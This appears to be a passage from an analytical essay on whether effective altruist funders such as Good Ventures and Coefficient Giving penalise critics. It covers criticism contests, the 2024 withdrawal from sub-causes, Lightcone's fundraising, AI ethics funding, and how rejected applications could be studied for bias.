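Their evidence for this last claim is mostly indirect. They pointed to the kinds of people who win grants, grantmakers' similar backgrounds, and reports of superiors who pressured critics. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a separately posted part of the essay, cites Cremer and Kemp's experience as an example, so the two best-known complaints aren't fully independent. When a reader asked about work the movement had suppressed, the authors answered that examples were naturally few because frightened people don't publish.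 That may be true, but it makes the claim almost impossible to refute.

Anonymity has the same drawback. It protected the authors if they were right about the danger, but it prevents anyone from finding out whether they later lost their grants. Lewars, who published his criticism under his own name, heard grantees ask what Coefficient Giving would think of their plans, which supports the claim about fear.

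### Prizes for criticism

Effective altruists have also paid people to disagree with them. The movement's 2022 Criticism and Red Teaming Contest gave top prizes to entries including a review of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and a review of an Open Philanthropy report on when transformative AI might arrive. Another entry, submitted before FTX collapsed that November, warned of conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and the entry won no prize.

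This looks like the pattern that *Doing EA Better* describes, but one contest isn't enough to establish it. Judges may prefer a critique that finds a specific error because they can check it. They also didn't know that FTX was about to collapse, and an essay can be weak even if its warning is correct.

Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest is better evidence of tolerance, because some of the winning essays disputed the belief that critics call the creed. In 2023 the contest awarded six essays a total of $225,000. One argued that an AI system was less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. Another argued from interest rates that investors didn't expect AI to transform the economy within 30 years.

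Neither contest is known to have changed an AI safety grant. The $225,000 was only about half a percent of Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety at the time. A prize pays for a finished essay, whereas a sceptic who wants to hire two researchers needs a grant. The contest therefore shows that Open Philanthropy would pay to hear objections, but gives little evidence about whether it would support a research group that kept making them.

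Journalism is a more continuous test of whether funders tolerate criticism. Transformer criticised the field's insularity and the secrecy of its political donors while getting most of its money from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving renews the grant, that will be stronger evidence of tolerance than the articles themselves, because the funder doesn't have to decide whether to keep paying a critic until the grant runs out.

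### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to TNW's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, and the centre reported more than 1,000 of them in its newsletter within a week.

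Open Philanthropy, the main funder, had helped to build the centre with more than $10 million in 2022 and 2023. The centre still attacked a company in which Good Ventures holds a stake worth billions, at the time when this could most harm the share price, which would be strange in a disciplined cartel.

It is too early to say whether the centre will lose funding over it. Less than three weeks have passed, and a funder would normally show its displeasure at the next grant renewal. The centre is also well known enough to find other donors, so its boldness doesn't show that a six-person group would take the same risk. Hendrycks, its director, also has an interest of his own, since he has advised xAI, a rival of Anthropic.

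### Good Ventures leaves several areas

The best-documented case of grantees losing funding for reasons other than the quality of their work is from 2024. Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that it didn't plan to enter new ones for a while. It said it had stretched itself too thin and wanted to concentrate on work its leaders felt more "bought in" to. It stressed that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work.

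Good Ventures didn't publish a list of what it was dropping, but readers of the forum thread *An update from Good Ventures* pieced one together. It included work on wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and "digital minds" (research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern), as well as projects linked to the rationalist community.

Moskovitz joined the thread and explained his reasons at unusual length. He said each grant he didn't fully believe in caused him stress and used up attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. For example, a group he had funded in 2019 later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco, and residents blamed Moskovitz, who hadn't voted for the man. He said he had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default.

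His objection to the rationalists was partly moral. They try to judge an idea separately from its author's other opinions, which they call "decoupling", and he thought this made room for people with repellent views. He no longer wanted to find out that someone he loathed had a platform and that "I paid for the platform". In another thread, a commenter connected the decision with people with racist views who attend rationalist events.

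Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference campus in Berkeley. He told Moskovitz that the new policy was more a blacklist of certain "methods, associations or conclusions" than a choice of priorities. Moskovitz answered that he had needed to use broad strokes because he couldn't know every grantee. Based on what Habryka had heard from others, he also accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended one and would try to reduce it.

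### Who lost money

Lightcone's case is the clearest because its work had impressed Good Ventures' advisers. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (Habryka 2024) reports on Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of what had helped people into useful careers. LessWrong cost $46 for each point of estimated impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Good Ventures would nevertheless refuse any project that involved "rationality community building", even as a small part of its work.

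Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants at Open Philanthropy, backed up part of this. He thought LessWrong had done a lot of good, but said his team hadn't decided whether to keep funding Lightcone when Good Ventures ruled it out.

The withdrawal wasn't the main cause of Lightcone's troubles, though. Its budget had already fallen from $8 million a year to $3 million during 2023, after FTX collapsed, and it later had to settle a lawsuit from the FTX estate. Open Philanthropy had also begun to pull back earlier. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* recommended $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and some exploratory projects.

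Habryka had to look for smaller donors. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, had each given $1 million in 2023, and readers of LessWrong contributed much of the rest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also helped, but it requires its recommenders to recuse themselves when they are friends of an applicant. Because Habryka was among the best-connected people in the network, about half of them usually had to do so for Lightcone, which cost it money.

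Lightcone Infrastructure's donations covered its costs in 2025. It said it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,458,355 from 69 supporters on a single donation site, so it seems to have narrowly survived.

Outcomes for others were mixed. Rethink Priorities, a research group, said in reply to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures...* that much of its recent work had been funded through the areas Good Ventures left.

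| Area | Main known loser | What replaced the money |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalist community building | Lightcone | Individual donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Farmed insects | Rethink Priorities | The Navigation Fund, until the end of 2026 |
| Other invertebrates and wild animals | Rethink Priorities | Nothing secure when it answered |
| Digital minds | Rethink Priorities, by its own rough estimate | Some short-term grants, and a fund at Longview for research on digital sentience |

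In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed itself. It became open again to research on digital minds and, case by case, to work on humanity's long-term future and more AI policy work from the political right. The last change bears on Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy avoided anyone even close to the right of centre. One reader replied "This is false" without giving evidence, but others named counterexamples, including the centrist Niskanen Center and a justice programme at the American Conservative Union, which received a grant in 2021. As a blanket statement, Habryka's claim is wrong, but the 2025 change suggests that Good Ventures had previously funded a narrower range of work.

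### A cartel, a monopsony or a free choice

The withdrawal was not cartel behavior, because one donor, Moskovitz, made the decision and other donors paid for some of what he dropped. He repeatedly said he wanted others to take over these areas, and nobody in either thread says he asked other donors not to fund them.

A donor is free to choose what he funds, and hardly anyone thinks he must pay for a venue that hosts speakers he despises. Moskovitz's decision to stop funding work on digital minds is harder to defend, because he said he considered the work valuable in expectation. He worried that it would make people think fears about AI depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. A funder who drops a subject because of how it sounds shapes what the field studies, whatever the merits of the research.

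The choice did so much damage because no other funder was as large as Good Ventures. Berger agreed that Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of what they considered their most valuable grants. Moskovitz said his apparent power came from the lack of other donors rather than formal control. Both comments roughly describe a monopsony. If there had been three funders of similar size, the same decision might have meant only a few months of paperwork for Lightcone.

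Habryka alleged that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from building rival sources of funding, including Lightspeed Grants and software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When he asked for support, they took six months and then declined to fund anything except LessWrong. If true, the discouragement would be worse than an unwelcome refusal, because a dominant buyer that hinders new buyers is abusing its position.

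But this is one man's account, based largely on private conversations. Another participant thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for these programmes, since he would be using them. Open Philanthropy also offered matching grants to the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund so that they would depend less on its opinion, according to *EA Funds organisational update*. Moskovitz told Habryka that he was sorry if the staff had put him off, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

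### Whether AI ethics lost money

Critics such as Gebru also complain that money for AI safety crowds out research on present harms. The simplest version of this complaint is that AI ethics would otherwise have received the money. That is unlikely for most of Moskovitz's grants, because Good Ventures' other priorities are global health, farm animals and pandemics, and these would probably have received more if it had never taken up AI.

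AI ethics also has its own funders. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations and two others. In October 2025 ten American foundations, led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, launched a coalition, Humanity AI, and promised $500 million over five years. Its subjects include democracy, education, work and culture. If it spends the money evenly, that will be $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025.

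Researchers whom effective altruist funders would never consider can seek funding elsewhere, though they have less money to compete for. Safety funding may even have helped them a little by making large foundations feel they had to address AI. Nobody has published a consistent record of ethics funding over time, so it is unclear whether it slowed as safety funding grew.

Crowding out is more plausible for policymakers' attention and students' time, which are scarcer than money. A senator's aide has time for only a few briefings a week, and a student can write only one thesis. A field with four times the budget can offer more fellowships, so some students who would have studied biased hiring systems may study interpretability instead. Ethics research could lose attention and people this way even though no ethics researcher had a grant taken away.

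Research methods can be disadvantaged in a similar way. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as interviews with users or experiments on emotional dependence. Researchers of all kinds considered such work valuable, though technical researchers valued it less and collaborated less with other disciplines. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". The work is rare, which researchers most often blamed on a lack of time, funding and access to participants. Many also described tensions with mentors and institutions.

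Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through one conference that attracts people from both fields, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in human research than most. Even so, the study suggests how a subject can be neglected without anyone being hostile to it. A funder may prefer a benchmark that takes two months to a study of people that takes a year. If the funder requests proposals that promise quick results, researchers who study people won't apply, so there will be no rejections to count.

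### What the rejected applications would show

Manifund counts 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025. There is no public count of the proposals Coefficient Giving turned down, or of how many of those came from critics. Without that information, a list of grants can't show whether the funder penalizes dissent.

A lower success rate for critics wouldn't be enough to show that a funder is biased against them. Suppose a funder accepts 40% of strong proposals and 5% of weak ones, whoever sends them. Of 50 critics who apply, 10 have strong proposals and 6 get grants (12%). Of 400 other applicants, 200 have strong proposals and 90 get grants (22.5%). The critics in this example succeed about half as often because a smaller share of their proposals are strong, even though the funder treats both groups alike.

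The opposite mistake, overlooking real bias because success rates are equal, is just as easy to make. If fear deters all but the best critics, 50 might apply with strong proposals and 11 might succeed. Their 22% success rate would match everyone else's, but a fair funder would have accepted about 20 of them.

An independent researcher with access to funders' files could avoid both mistakes. Reviewers would rescore old proposals without knowing who wrote them or what the applicants had said about the funder. If critics had won fewer grants than other applicants with the same scores, that would be strong evidence of a penalty. Most grants at Coefficient Giving don't begin with an application, so the researcher would also need the write-ups in which its staff first suggest a grant. Comparing several funders' files could also show whether any funder changed its mind after hearing that another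 had refused an applicant.

Applicants might reasonably want their proposals kept private, but a researcher could sign a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals. Those totals would still leave out people who kept their criticism to themselves. The researcher could at least survey them anonymously about what they held back and why.

### Penalties, newcomers and criticism

The evidence is mixed on the third test, whether dissenters lose grants, posts or access. There is good evidence that people in the field are afraid to criticise funders, but little evidence that a funder has cut anyone off for an opinion about AI risk, and prominent critics have kept working. MIRI has disagreed with the main funder's outlook for a decade. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports about $1.8 million from some 350 donors, 195 of them new, and another $1.6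 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The total was well short of MIRI's $6 million target. The rationalists did lose money over their associations and norms of debate, which is a penalty for nonconformity, if not for dissent about AI.

The field does somewhat better on openness to newcomers. Founders whom Coefficient Giving doesn't know can apply to Project Tailwind, though it won't attract many who doubt that AI safety matters. People with other priorities do enter at junior levels. One effective altruist has complained that the introductory course run by BlueDot, a training organisation, covers discrimination and copyright before catastrophe, and that some of its graduates seemed unaware of existential risk. In the study of scientists' deaths, outsiders entered a field after a dominant figure died. But when Good Ventures stopped funding certain sub-causes,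 most of the known replacement money came from people already close to the field, so there is little sign that Good Ventures had been keeping other donors out.

Criticism has had some effect on decisions, which is the fifth test. Good Ventures resumed funding work on digital minds after about a year of complaints, although it didn't say that they were the reason, and Coefficient Giving now publicly asks for the rival donors its critics wanted. More radical proposals, such as giving members a say over grants, have made no progress. After the argument in 2024, Moskovitz decided to explain less because he felt that every explanation led to more attacks: "I'll choose to be less legible instead." His decision is understandable, since he had spent hours answering strangers about his own money, but it makes it harder for critics to tell whether he has heard them.
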